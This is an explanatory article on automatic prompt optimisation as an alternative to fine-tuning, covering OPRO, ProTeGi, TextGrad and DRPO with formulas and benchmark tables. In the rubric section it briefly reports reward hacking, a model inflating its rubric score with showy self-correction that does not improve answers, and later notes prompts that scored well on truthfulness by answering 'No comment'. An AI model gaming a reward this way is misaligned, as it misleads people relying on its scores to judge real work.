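# Reward-guided prompt optimisation as an alternative to fine-tuning language models

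## How a prompt can be trained while the model stays fixed

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for instructions that make a language model perform better at a task. A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on its prompt, the text it receives. Developers often change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights through further training. Prompt optimisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompt instead. Software runs the model with a candidate prompt, scores the results, has a language model write a revised prompt, and repeats the process.

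The target model is the one whose behaviour the search is meant to change. Researchers call it frozen because its weights stay the same throughout. The prompt writer is the language model that proposes revisions. One model can fill both roles, as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did for Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*. The search starts from a seed prompt, which may be a single line, and often produces a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every user input. The goal is a reusable prompt, and Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, look for one that works on examples not used in the search.

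### Rewards, rubrics and judges

A rollout is one run of the target model on one task, including its reasoning and any use of tools, followed by scoring. The score, called the reward, is the number that the search tries to raise. If a task has one right answer, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with it. Some tasks, such as writing a letter of advice, have no answer key, so developers write a list of criteria for a good output, called a rubric, and a language model, called the judge, applies it.

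*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets out a common way to do the arithmetic. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, the judge returns $v_k = 1$ if the output meets criterion $k$ and $v_k = 0$ if it does not. Each criterion carries a weight $w_k$, the weights add up to one, and the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, v_k(x,y).$$

Other set-ups skip the itemised checks. In *Judging the Judges* (2026) each judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating.

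A rubric can also score the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The reward in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) combines a rubric score for the reasoning with +1 for a correct final answer or −1 for a wrong one. This gives the search more information than correctness alone, but it can also reward reasoning that looks careful and is wrong. According to *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model can inflate its rubric score with visible self-correction that doesn't improve the answer. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

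### One objective, two things to adjust

A model usually samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same prompt and input can lead to different outputs. The quantity worth raising is therefore an average, over inputs $x$ from the task distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and over the outputs $y$ that the model might write:

$$J(p,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p,\,x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

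Here $p$ is the prompt, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid p,x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights writes $y$ after reading $p$ and $x$. Fine-tuning on rewards holds the prompt at some $p_0$ and searches over the weights. Prompt optimisation holds the weights at their existing values $\theta_0$ and searches over the prompt:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} J(p_0,\theta), \qquad p^* = \arg\max_{p} J(p,\theta_0).$$

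Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, treat tuning prompts and tuning weights as one problem so that they can compare their prompt search with reinforcement learning on the same terms. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, similarly distinguish a system's numerical parameters from its textual ones.

Optimising a prompt differs in practice from optimising weights, even though the two look symmetric on paper. Weights are continuous, so calculus can give the direction in which a small change raises the reward. Ordinary text is discrete, and no word is a tiny step from "carefully", so a search over text has to propose whole revisions and test them. Editing the prompt $p$ is also more limited, because it can only elicit what the frozen weights already produce in response to some text, whereas editing the weights $\theta$ changes how the model responds to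 a given text.

Researchers cannot compute the average exactly, so they estimate it on finite sets of examples. The prompt writer works from failures on the training examples, and the search uses validation examples to choose between candidates. Researchers keep the test set out of the search and use it for the reported result, because a search that compares dozens of prompts on the same validation examples will tend to pick one that was partly lucky, and its validation score will overstate how well it performs. On most of their benchmarks, Zhou and Cheng used 150 training, 300 validation and 300 test examples.

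### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. It adjusts $\theta$ to make each desired output more probable, token by token, by minimising the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the examples. The calculation uses no reward, so the method serves the objective above only as far as the examples are good. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) argues that human-written solutions can hold a reasoning model back, because they often leave out the reflection and checking that led to the answer.

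Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The model attempts a task, a scorer assigns a reward, and the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make well-rewarded outputs more probable. This requires tasks and a scorer, but no worked solutions. It can also change how a model reasons without anyone describing the change. The DeepSeek-AI team found that the frequency of reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold in the output of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, during training. An optimised prompt would have to include an instruction or an example to produce such a habit.

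Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning method that Agrawal and colleagues chose as the rival to their prompt search. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces the prediction with a group average. For each question the model writes $G$ outputs, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of output $i$ is

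$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the right answer and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. Clipping keeps each update small, and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

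If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) treats this as a reason to seek more varied answers within the group. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the method can also favour longer responses, and that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects this bias.

GRPO reduces each rollout to a number, whereas a prompt writer can read the whole transcript, along with the judge's remarks or a compiler's error message. Agrawal and colleagues argue that prompt search can therefore learn from fewer rollouts.

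### The loop in a small example

*Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how these searches generally work. They start with one or more candidate prompts, evaluate them, select and alter the promising ones, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the scores level off. The example that follows is invented, including its numbers.

The task is to solve word problems, and the seed prompt is "Solve the problem." Two problems are for training. One is to find the cost of 12 pens at three for £2 (£8), and the other is to find when a 95-minute film ends if it starts at 9:40 (11:15). Two more are for validation. One is to find how many apples Sam has left after starting with 20, giving away a quarter and eating three of the rest (12). The other is to find how many cuts turn a 2.5-metre rope into 50-centimetre pieces (four). The rubric gives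 0.6 for a correct final answer, 0.2 if the written reasoning shows every calculation, and 0.2 if it includes a check of the result.

With the seed prompt, the target model writes only its answers. It gets the pens problem right but wrongly says the film ends at 11:35. The prompt writer receives the seed prompt, the two training transcripts and the judge's scores, and adds: "Write out each calculation on its own line before you answer." The target model then adds the 95 minutes in two steps and gets the correct time, 11:15. It also shows its working on the validation problems, but it still answers "five" to the rope question because it counts pieces instead of cuts.

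In the second round, the training transcripts lack only a check of the answer, so the prompt writer adds the instruction "Then work backwards from your answer to confirm it." Both training scores become perfect, but the target model now gets the apple problem wrong. Working backwards from 12, it adds the three eaten apples to get 15, then adds a quarter of 15 when it should add a third. It fails to reach 20 and replaces its correct answer with 13. For the rope problem, it confirms that five pieces of 50 centimetres make 2.5 metres and again answers "five".

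| Prompt | Pens (training) | Film (training) | Training mean | Apples (validation) | Rope (validation) | Validation mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| First revision | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.5** |
| Second revision | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The search keeps the first revision, which has the highest validation mean, although the second looked better on the training problems. This result depends on the rubric's weights. If each criterion counted for a third, the validation means would be 0.17, 0.50 and 0.67, and the search, working as designed, would keep the second revision, which answers neither validation problem correctly.

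Real searches work the same way but use more examples. Krazius and colleagues ran three rounds with 100, 200 or 300 examples, half for training and half for validation, and then tested the chosen prompt on 200 others. Zhou and Cheng built a pool of 100 prompts. Each revision in their method responds to three training examples, at least one of them a failure, and enters the pool only if it beats its parent prompt on those same three. This filter is very noisy but takes little compute. They then use the full validation set to choose among 20 prompts from the pool, and place the winner unchanged before every test question.

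### Other ways to improve outputs with frozen weights

Some techniques improve the answer to one input without producing a reusable prompt. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, up to four times in the experiments, then starts from scratch on the next input. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent writes down a lesson after a failed attempt and rereads it when it tries the same task again. Its memory usually held one to three lessons. In best-of-n selection, the simplest of the three, the model writes n answers to one input and a scorer picks the best.

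Soft prompts are learned vectors rather than words, and they carry over to new inputs. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls them "virtual tokens". They go in front of the input, and gradient methods can tune them while the model's weights stay frozen. Activation steering typically adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text, and it changes neither the weights nor the input. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should be considered a form of adaptation in its own right, alongside fine-tuning and prompting.

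### What each route requires

| Route | Access to the model | Work before use | Data | Extra cost on every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | Send prompts, read outputs | Many rollouts, plus calls to the prompt writer and any judge | Tasks with a scorer | The tokens of the longer prompt |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Train the weights | Gradient training | Inputs with desired outputs | None |
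| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Train the weights | Many rollouts and gradient training | Tasks with a scorer | None, unless the model learns to write at greater length |
| Soft prompts | Usually gradients through the frozen weights | Gradient training of a few vectors | Task examples | A few virtual tokens |
| Activation steering | Internal activations | Often little: comparing activations on contrasting prompts | Pairs of contrasting prompts, or labelled examples | A vector addition, no tokens |
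| Self-Refine, best-of-n | Send prompts, read outputs | Little | A scorer for best-of-n | Several further generations |

Access often determines whether developers fine-tune a model or optimise its prompt. Agrawal and colleagues point out that many developers cannot fine-tune the largest or best models. Searching for a prompt only requires being able to call the model.

Prompt search still takes computation. For Zhou and Cheng, validating 20 prompts on 300 examples took 6,000 runs of the target model, on top of the runs that built the pool. A whole search lasted between half an hour and nearly six and a half hours on A100 graphics processors, with models of eight and nine billion weights. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts in their comparison. The DeepSeek-AI team reported that training DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.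 DeepSeek-R1 is a large general reasoning model, so that figure is a poor guide to the cost of fine-tuning a small model for one task.

An optimised prompt must be sent with every call, so one that is 1,000 tokens longer than its seed adds a billion input tokens over a million calls. Fine-tuning stores the change in the model's weights, so the prompt doesn't need the extra instructions. However, a developer can withdraw a prompt at once, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo. Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting as needing little data and compute but mixed in reliability, because small changes in wording or in the order of examples can alter the result. They judge that full fine-tuning usually improves the target task reliably but can damage other abilities. They drew these ratings from published work without running new experiments, and they call them indicative.

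## Early prompt search: OPRO and ProTeGi

Prompt search grew out of instructions that people had found by hand. The best known is "Let's think step by step". *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) placed it at the start of the model's answer, let the model write out its reasoning, and used a second call to extract the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, this raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems.

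The researchers then tried 15 other phrases on MultiArith. "First," did almost as well, at 77.3%, while "Let's think" reached 57.5% and "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5%, slightly worse than no phrase. Every phrase that encouraged reasoning helped, but by very different amounts. Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically.

### Search by score

One solution is to generate many instructions, test them and keep the best. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), and later researchers use the same approach as a control for more elaborate searches. APE gives the prompt writer a few inputs with their correct outputs and has it guess an instruction that could have produced those outputs. It collects 50 guesses by default, runs the target model with each,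 and selects the highest scorer. To save computation, it can score all the candidates on a small sample first, then test only the promising ones on more examples. The selected instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in a suite of short language problems.

Zhou and colleagues also tried further rounds, in which the prompt writer paraphrased the best candidates. The average candidate improved, but the best one tended to stay the same, so they left these rounds out of the default method.

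APE was also used to search for a better version of "Let's think step by step". The model wrote reasoning after that sentence, and cases with wrong answers were discarded. APE then searched for the phrase that made the remaining reasoning most probable. The best phrase began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and raised GSM8K accuracy from 40.7% to 43.0%. Another experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some instructions that scored very high for truthfulness led the model to answer "No comment", which is never false but is uninformative.

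In its default form, APE's prompt writer works without knowing how other candidates scored. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, supplied that information in a method called Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO). At each step the prompt writer receives a text called the meta-prompt, which contains:

- the 20 best instructions so far, each with its accuracy on the training problems, sorted from lowest to highest;
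- three training problems with their answers, and a placeholder showing where the new instruction will go;
- directions to write an instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

At each step, the prompt writer produces eight new instructions. The software scores each on about 260 GSM8K training problems and adds the best to the list. The default is 200 steps, so a full search can test 1,600 instructions and run the target model more than 400,000 times. Listing the best instructions last worked better than listing them first or in random order, and hiding the scores from the prompt writer made the search perform worse.

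The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set for two Google models. PaLM 2-L had no training in following instructions, and text-bison did.

| Instruction | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| APE's phrase | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Best found by OPRO | **80.2%** | **68.5%** |

The best instruction OPRO found for PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It beat the empty prompt by 46 points and the standard "Let's think step by step" by eight. The gains for text-bison were smaller, at 12 and four points, because that model already did fairly well with no instruction. These gains are slightly overstated, since Yang and colleagues list whichever instruction did best on the test set. APE's phrase came from a search on text-davinci-002, where it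 beat "Let's think step by step", but it scored 13 points lower than that sentence on PaLM 2-L.

Feeding the scores back helped. When the prompt-writing model produced 50 instructions in one step, none beat the seed prompt, "Let's solve the problem." After testing about 50 instructions, the step-by-step search had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3% on the test set.

It is harder to say what the prompt writer could have learned from the scores, because similar instructions scored very differently. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together" reached 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that instruction with the standard one, reached only 49.4%. Training accuracy was also often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy, so the search was partly selecting instructions that happened to suit the training problems.

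The method also needs capable models. When *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the experiment with Llama 2 70B, the search ended with the prompt "The correlation is present", which scored 28.0% on GSM8K, compared with 39.4% for the standard "Let's think step by step". OPRO's prompts also scored lower than the standard one on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, but between five and six points higher on Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemini Pro.

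### Search by written criticism

A score shows that an instruction failed, but not how. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, had the prompt writer read the target model's mistakes and explain them before revising anything. They called the explanations "gradients", after the directions that calculus gives in weight training, and named the method Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients (ProTeGi). One round works as follows:

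1. Run the current prompt on a batch of training examples and collect the errors.
2. Show the prompt writer the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. For each reason, ask for a revised prompt that fixes the problem.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each revision.
5. Test a sample of the candidates and carry the best four into the next round.

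Carrying several candidates forward, called beam search, keeps the search from depending on one lucky or unlucky revision. On a task of detecting jailbreaks (attempts to make a chatbot break its own rules), beam search scored 0.85, compared with 0.82 for following only the best candidate and 0.80 for generating all the candidates in a single round.

Testing every candidate on every example would take too many calls, so ProTeGi treats the fifth step as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each candidate is a machine with an unknown payout, and each test on a few examples is one pull of the lever. A rule called upper confidence bound picks the next candidate to test by finding the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

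$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}}.$$

Here $Q_t(p)$ is the candidate's estimated score at time $t$, $N_t(p)$ is the number of examples it has already been tested on, and $c$ sets how much the search favours little-tested candidates. A candidate therefore gets more tests if it has done well or has had few tests so far. With 50 tests per candidate on average, this rule scored 0.85 on jailbreak detection, compared with 0.77 for dividing the tests equally.

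Pryzant and colleagues also tested the method on detecting hate speech, false statements and Arabic sarcasm, using GPT-3.5-turbo. Measured by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, ProTeGi improved on the seed prompts by an average of 15.3% and on a paraphrase search modelled on APE by 3.9%. Performance on all four tasks peaked at around three rounds. These scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the best among the prompts left at the end.

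The criticism could be wrong. In one jailbreak example, a user asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project, and the target model failed to flag the message. The prompt writer's criticism was that the prompt was "too narrowly focused on detecting jailbreak attacks", even though detecting them was the task. The revised prompt began "Classify whether a message is related to child grooming". The criticism and editing steps had no way to catch this mistake, so the search relied on the scores to remove the new prompt.

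Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended written criticism to systems that make several model calls in sequence. In their simplest example, a prompt leads to an answer and a second call evaluates the answer. TextGrad first asks a model how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. It then shows the model the prompt, the answer and this advice, and asks how the prompt should change. The procedure imitates backpropagation, which works backwards through a neural network to find how each weight contributed to an error. For a longer system, the rule is

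$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w \,\in\, \mathrm{successors}(v)} \nabla\!\left(v,\, w,\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right).$$

The notation is borrowed from calculus, but every term is a piece of written advice. The variable $v$ is a text such as a prompt, each $w$ is something the system produced directly from $v$, and $\nabla$ is a call that returns advice on how to change $v$, given the advice about $w$. If a prompt feeds into three later steps, the optimiser gathers three sets of advice before revising the prompt.

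In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o criticised and revised prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo over 12 rounds, with three examples in each. Revisions were kept only if they did better on validation examples. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.9% to 81.1%. The seed prompt already included an instruction to think step by step, and the final version added instructions to restate the problem, explain each calculation and check each step. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used the DSPy framework to search for eight worked examples to put in the prompt, and this reached the same accuracy. These experiments optimised one prompt for one call to the target model, so they are weak evidence that advice remains useful after passing through a long chain.

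### Do the criticisms work like gradients?

If written criticism works like a gradient, it should carry information from the training examples into the prompt, and false information should make the prompt worse. In December 2025, Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used three sets of hard problems. GPQA Diamond has expert-level science questions, Multistep Arithmetic defines new mathematical operators, and Web of Lies involves working out which of several characters are telling the truth.

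Each search ran for ten rounds, with three training examples per round. In the "naive" version, every revised prompt replaced the previous one. In the "validated" version, the prompt writer produced three revisions per round, and the best replaced the old prompt only if it scored higher on 50 validation problems. The researchers ran 30 naive searches and five validated ones for each condition.

In the main test, they gave the prompt writer wrong answers labelled as correct. They shifted the answer key by one option on GPQA, used random answers on Web of Lies, and added a random number between −10 and 10 to the answers on Multistep Arithmetic. Training a model's weights on such labels would normally damage its performance, but none of the 12 comparisons between prompts written with correct and incorrect labels showed a significant drop in test accuracy.

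This doesn't prove that wrong labels are harmless. The naive comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, but the validated ones had only a 12% chance, and both could have missed smaller effects. Removing the labels caused a significant drop in performance in the naive searches on Web of Lies, but not on the other tasks. A plausible reason is that even a wrong answer shows the prompt writer what form an answer should take.

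Other results also fit the analogy badly:

- Asking for a revised prompt in a single step generally did about as well as passing advice backwards through three calls. The longer procedure was significantly better only in the naive searches on Web of Lies.
- Repeating the 30 training examples ten times left training accuracy about where it was after the first pass. A model trained by gradient descent would normally start to memorise so small a set.
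- When the labels were consistently wrong, the repeated training also failed to teach the target model the wrong answers.

The feedback still had some value. Accuracy rose on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic when the prompt writer saw only the old prompt and a request to improve it. Feedback from examples did even better on Multistep Arithmetic, and also did better on Web of Lies in the naive searches.

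To see what the revisions were doing, Melcer and colleagues examined an especially successful prompt for the Web of Lies puzzles. It came from a search in which a language model acted as critic and judged the answers without seeing the answer key. In these puzzles, "unknown" is the correct answer for characters who cannot be classified, but such characters are uncommon. In the decisive round, the target model had answered "unknown" to everything. The critic wrongly said that all three characters in one puzzle were truthful, when one of them could not be classified. The prompt writer concluded that the puzzles always had definite answers and put this in the prompt in capital letters.

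The claim is false, but it raised accuracy. The target model answered "unknown" far too often, so banning that answer fixed more mistakes than it caused. When the researchers tested the prompt with each of its eight sections removed and with each section alone, the section containing the claim stood out. Searches that used the answer key usually produced a more accurate instruction, to try several approaches before concluding "unknown", but the target model often followed it only partway before giving up and answering "unknown".

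Melcer and colleagues think that revised prompts mostly help with general habits: formatting the answer, writing out the reasoning, staying within the length limit and not giving up. The prompts rarely include lessons from individual questions. That would explain why wrong labels did so little harm, because a prompt writer can detect that the target model stops too early even when the answer key is wrong. It would also explain why APE did well without criticism. In a follow-up on Web of Lies, validation did not significantly improve on accepting every revision when each round had one new candidate, but it did when each round had five. Having more candidates to choose from seems to have mattered more than rejecting bad ones.

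The study covers one model and one implementation, and its results varied a lot between runs. They also differ from OPRO's finding that scores keep rising over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that newer models write a fairly complete prompt on the first attempt, which leaves less for later rounds to add.

A larger analysis supports the idea that general habits matter, though only on some tasks. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, collected nearly 20,000 prompt revisions from three optimisers and five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. In their main analysis, they ran 60 statistical tests on about 2,100 revisions by DSPy, and two results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On tasks that require following a sequence of operations, revisions that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated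 with accuracy gains about six points larger than those of other revisions. Revisions that added irrelevant or redundant material were associated with results six points worse. Gong and Wen adjusted for differences between the prompts before each revision, but optimisers often change several things at once, so the particular edits may not have caused these differences.

### How much chain-of-thought instructions still add

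Gong and Wen's models averaged 97% on GSM8K and MultiArith before the prompt search began, so a better instruction could improve their scores very little. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so these models no longer need a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" to do so.

Smaller models without this training still benefit from chain-of-thought prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared these prompts with direct-answer prompts on 25 tasks. Chain-of-thought prompts raised mean accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A single adjustment to the model's internal state reached 85% and 86% with a tenth as many tokens. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed the adjustment separately for each question, using attempts already sorted into right and wrong,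 so it can't readily replace a prompt. The result suggests that the models could already reach many of the answers without writing out the steps.

There is little direct evidence for models trained to reason. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) compared the two kinds of prompt on 40 problems that required drawing inferences from clinical information. The chain-of-thought prompt changed the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 22.8% to 22.3% and that of DeepSeek R1 from 23.3% to 28.3%. Among models not specially trained to reason, GPT-4o stayed at 15.0% and GPT-4o-mini rose from 10.5% to 18.3%. Except for DeepSeek R1, the results are consistent with stronger models needing the instruction less, but 40 problems are too few to establish this.

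Reasoning may still matter even when the instruction brings only a small benefit. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) told two reasoning models, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, to give only the answer. Kimi's accuracy fell to 3% on classifying text as positive or negative and to 2% on maths. The paper concludes that these models cannot work without writing out their steps, and reports that stricter instructions about the output format did not help. However, guessing would get about half of the positive-or-negative questions right, so a score of 3% suggests that Kimi mostly failed to give a usable answer. This makes the result a poor measure of how much the reasoning contributes.

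More reasoning can also make answers worse. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites a finding that step-by-step reasoning with OpenAI's o1-preview lowered accuracy by up to 36.3% on some tasks from cognitive psychology. The guide still recommends telling newer reasoning models to "think hard", because models that set their own level of effort sometimes set it too low. In one of its trials, a model answered after less than five seconds of reasoning.

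## Aligning a base model by prompt alone: DRPO

OPRO, ProTeGi and TextGrad mostly searched for prompts that raise accuracy on tasks with right answers. Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization (DRPO) aims more broadly to make a model answer ordinary requests helpfully and refuse harmful ones. A base model, trained only to predict the next word of existing text, does neither reliably. It may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant through alignment training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations and often reinforcement learning from human preferences. Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, tried to get the same result by searching for a prompt.

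### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Aligning a base model by prompt alone makes sense only if the model already has most of what an assistant needs. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. *LIMA* fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, whose questions varied but whose answers shared one style, and produced a strong assistant.

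Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how alignment training changes a model's choice of each token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write answers. At each token, they gave the base version the same question and the answer so far, and checked which token it would choose next. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most largely concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The two models differed more near the start of an answer and mostly agreed on the factual content.

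This is weaker support than the percentages suggest. The base model was always continuing an answer the chat model had begun, so the test doesn't show that the base model would have begun well on its own. A few tokens can also matter a great deal, since "cannot" instead of "Sure" may determine whether the model refuses.

Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the missing style with a prompt, which they called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment). It contains general instructions and three in-context examples, each a sample question with a model answer. The answers open warmly, often list numbered points and end with a summary. One of the questions asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money. The answer explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

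They tested URIAL on just-eval-instruct, a benchmark they had assembled. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary queries from one to five for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the official instruction-tuned version. Llama 2 70B with URIAL also beat its chat version, by 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama 2 7B scored below its chat version, by 4.33 to 4.47.

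### Two searches

People wrote URIAL's instructions and examples. DRPO searches for both, with GPT-4 Turbo as prompt writer and judge.

The first stage improves the in-context examples. It starts with 16 pairs of queries and draft answers, three from URIAL and the rest written by GPT-4 Turbo. Half the queries are harmful requests. The judge criticises each answer and the prompt writer rewrites it, and this is repeated for five rounds in total. The finished examples can be used with any target model.

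The second stage searches for a system prompt for one target model, starting from "You are a helpful assistant." Each step takes a query from a pool of 180 and adds the two finished examples that most resemble it. The target model answers, the judge scores and criticises the answer, and the prompt writer revises the system prompt.

Singla and colleagues describe both stages as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning:

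- The state $s_t$ is the text under revision, either an example's answer or the system prompt.
- The action $a_t$ is the judge's written criticism.
- The transition $s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$ is the prompt writer's revision in response to that criticism.
- The reward $r_t$ is the judge's score.

No model learns from DRPO's rewards. The procedure is close to ProTeGi's cycle of criticism, revision and beam search. At each of the second stage's 20 steps, it keeps the two best prompts and writes three revisions of each. Singla and colleagues count 120 prompts and 120 answers from the target model, which is far fewer than in a full OPRO search. The drawback is that a prompt's score at each step depends on one answer to one query.

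### Choosing the criteria for each query

A request for a poem and a question about the news call for different qualities, so DRPO lets the rubric vary. The judge sees a query along with a list of 14 criteria, including factuality, safety, conciseness, empathy, creativity and "limitations", meaning that the answer admits what an AI system cannot know or do. It analyses the query, picks between two and five criteria, and can propose new ones. It then scores the answer from one to five on each. If $C_x$ is the set of criteria chosen for query $x$, the reward for answer $y$ is the plain average

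$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{|C_x|}\sum_{c \in C_x} r_c(x,y).$$

In the paper's example, the query is for average December temperatures by US state, and the target model replies with a list of figures. The judge chooses three criteria and gives 4 for factuality, 5 for helpfulness and 2 for limitations, because the answer doesn't acknowledge the limits of its data. The reward is $(4+5+2)/3 \approx 3.67$. Without the limitations criterion, it would have been 4.5 and would barely have reflected the problem. The prompt writer then replaces the seed prompt with a longer one, telling the model that it has no access to the internet or real-time data and should make clear when an answer comes from general knowledge.

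Singla and colleagues present such changes as evidence that the search finds each model's weaknesses. The line about lacking internet access is poor evidence, because the prompt writer's standing instructions already include listing limitations, with lack of internet access as an example. The final prompts for Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both mention it. Other lines look more specific to the model. Mistral's prompt includes a warning against repetition, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's includes one against technical jargon.

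### Scores against instruction-tuned models

Singla and colleagues used just-eval-instruct with a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each score below is the average over the five criteria other than safety. "Tuned" means the developer's own instruction-tuned or chat version, and the basic prompt has no examples.

| Model | Base, basic prompt | Base, URIAL | Base, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt | Tuned, DRPO |
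|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 3.56 | **4.06** | 3.66 | **4.06** |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 | **4.36** |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | unclear | 3.88 | 4.07 | **4.40** |

The figure is missing because the paper's URIAL scores for the base Llama 3 8B are identical to those for the tuned Mistral 7B on every criterion, which looks like a copying error.

The abstract says that base models with DRPO outperform their tuned counterparts. That holds for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, but not for Llama 3 8B, the newest of the three. Even for the first two, the result depends on giving the tuned models only a basic prompt. When both versions have DRPO prompts, the base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B tie, and the tuned Llama models outperform their base versions.

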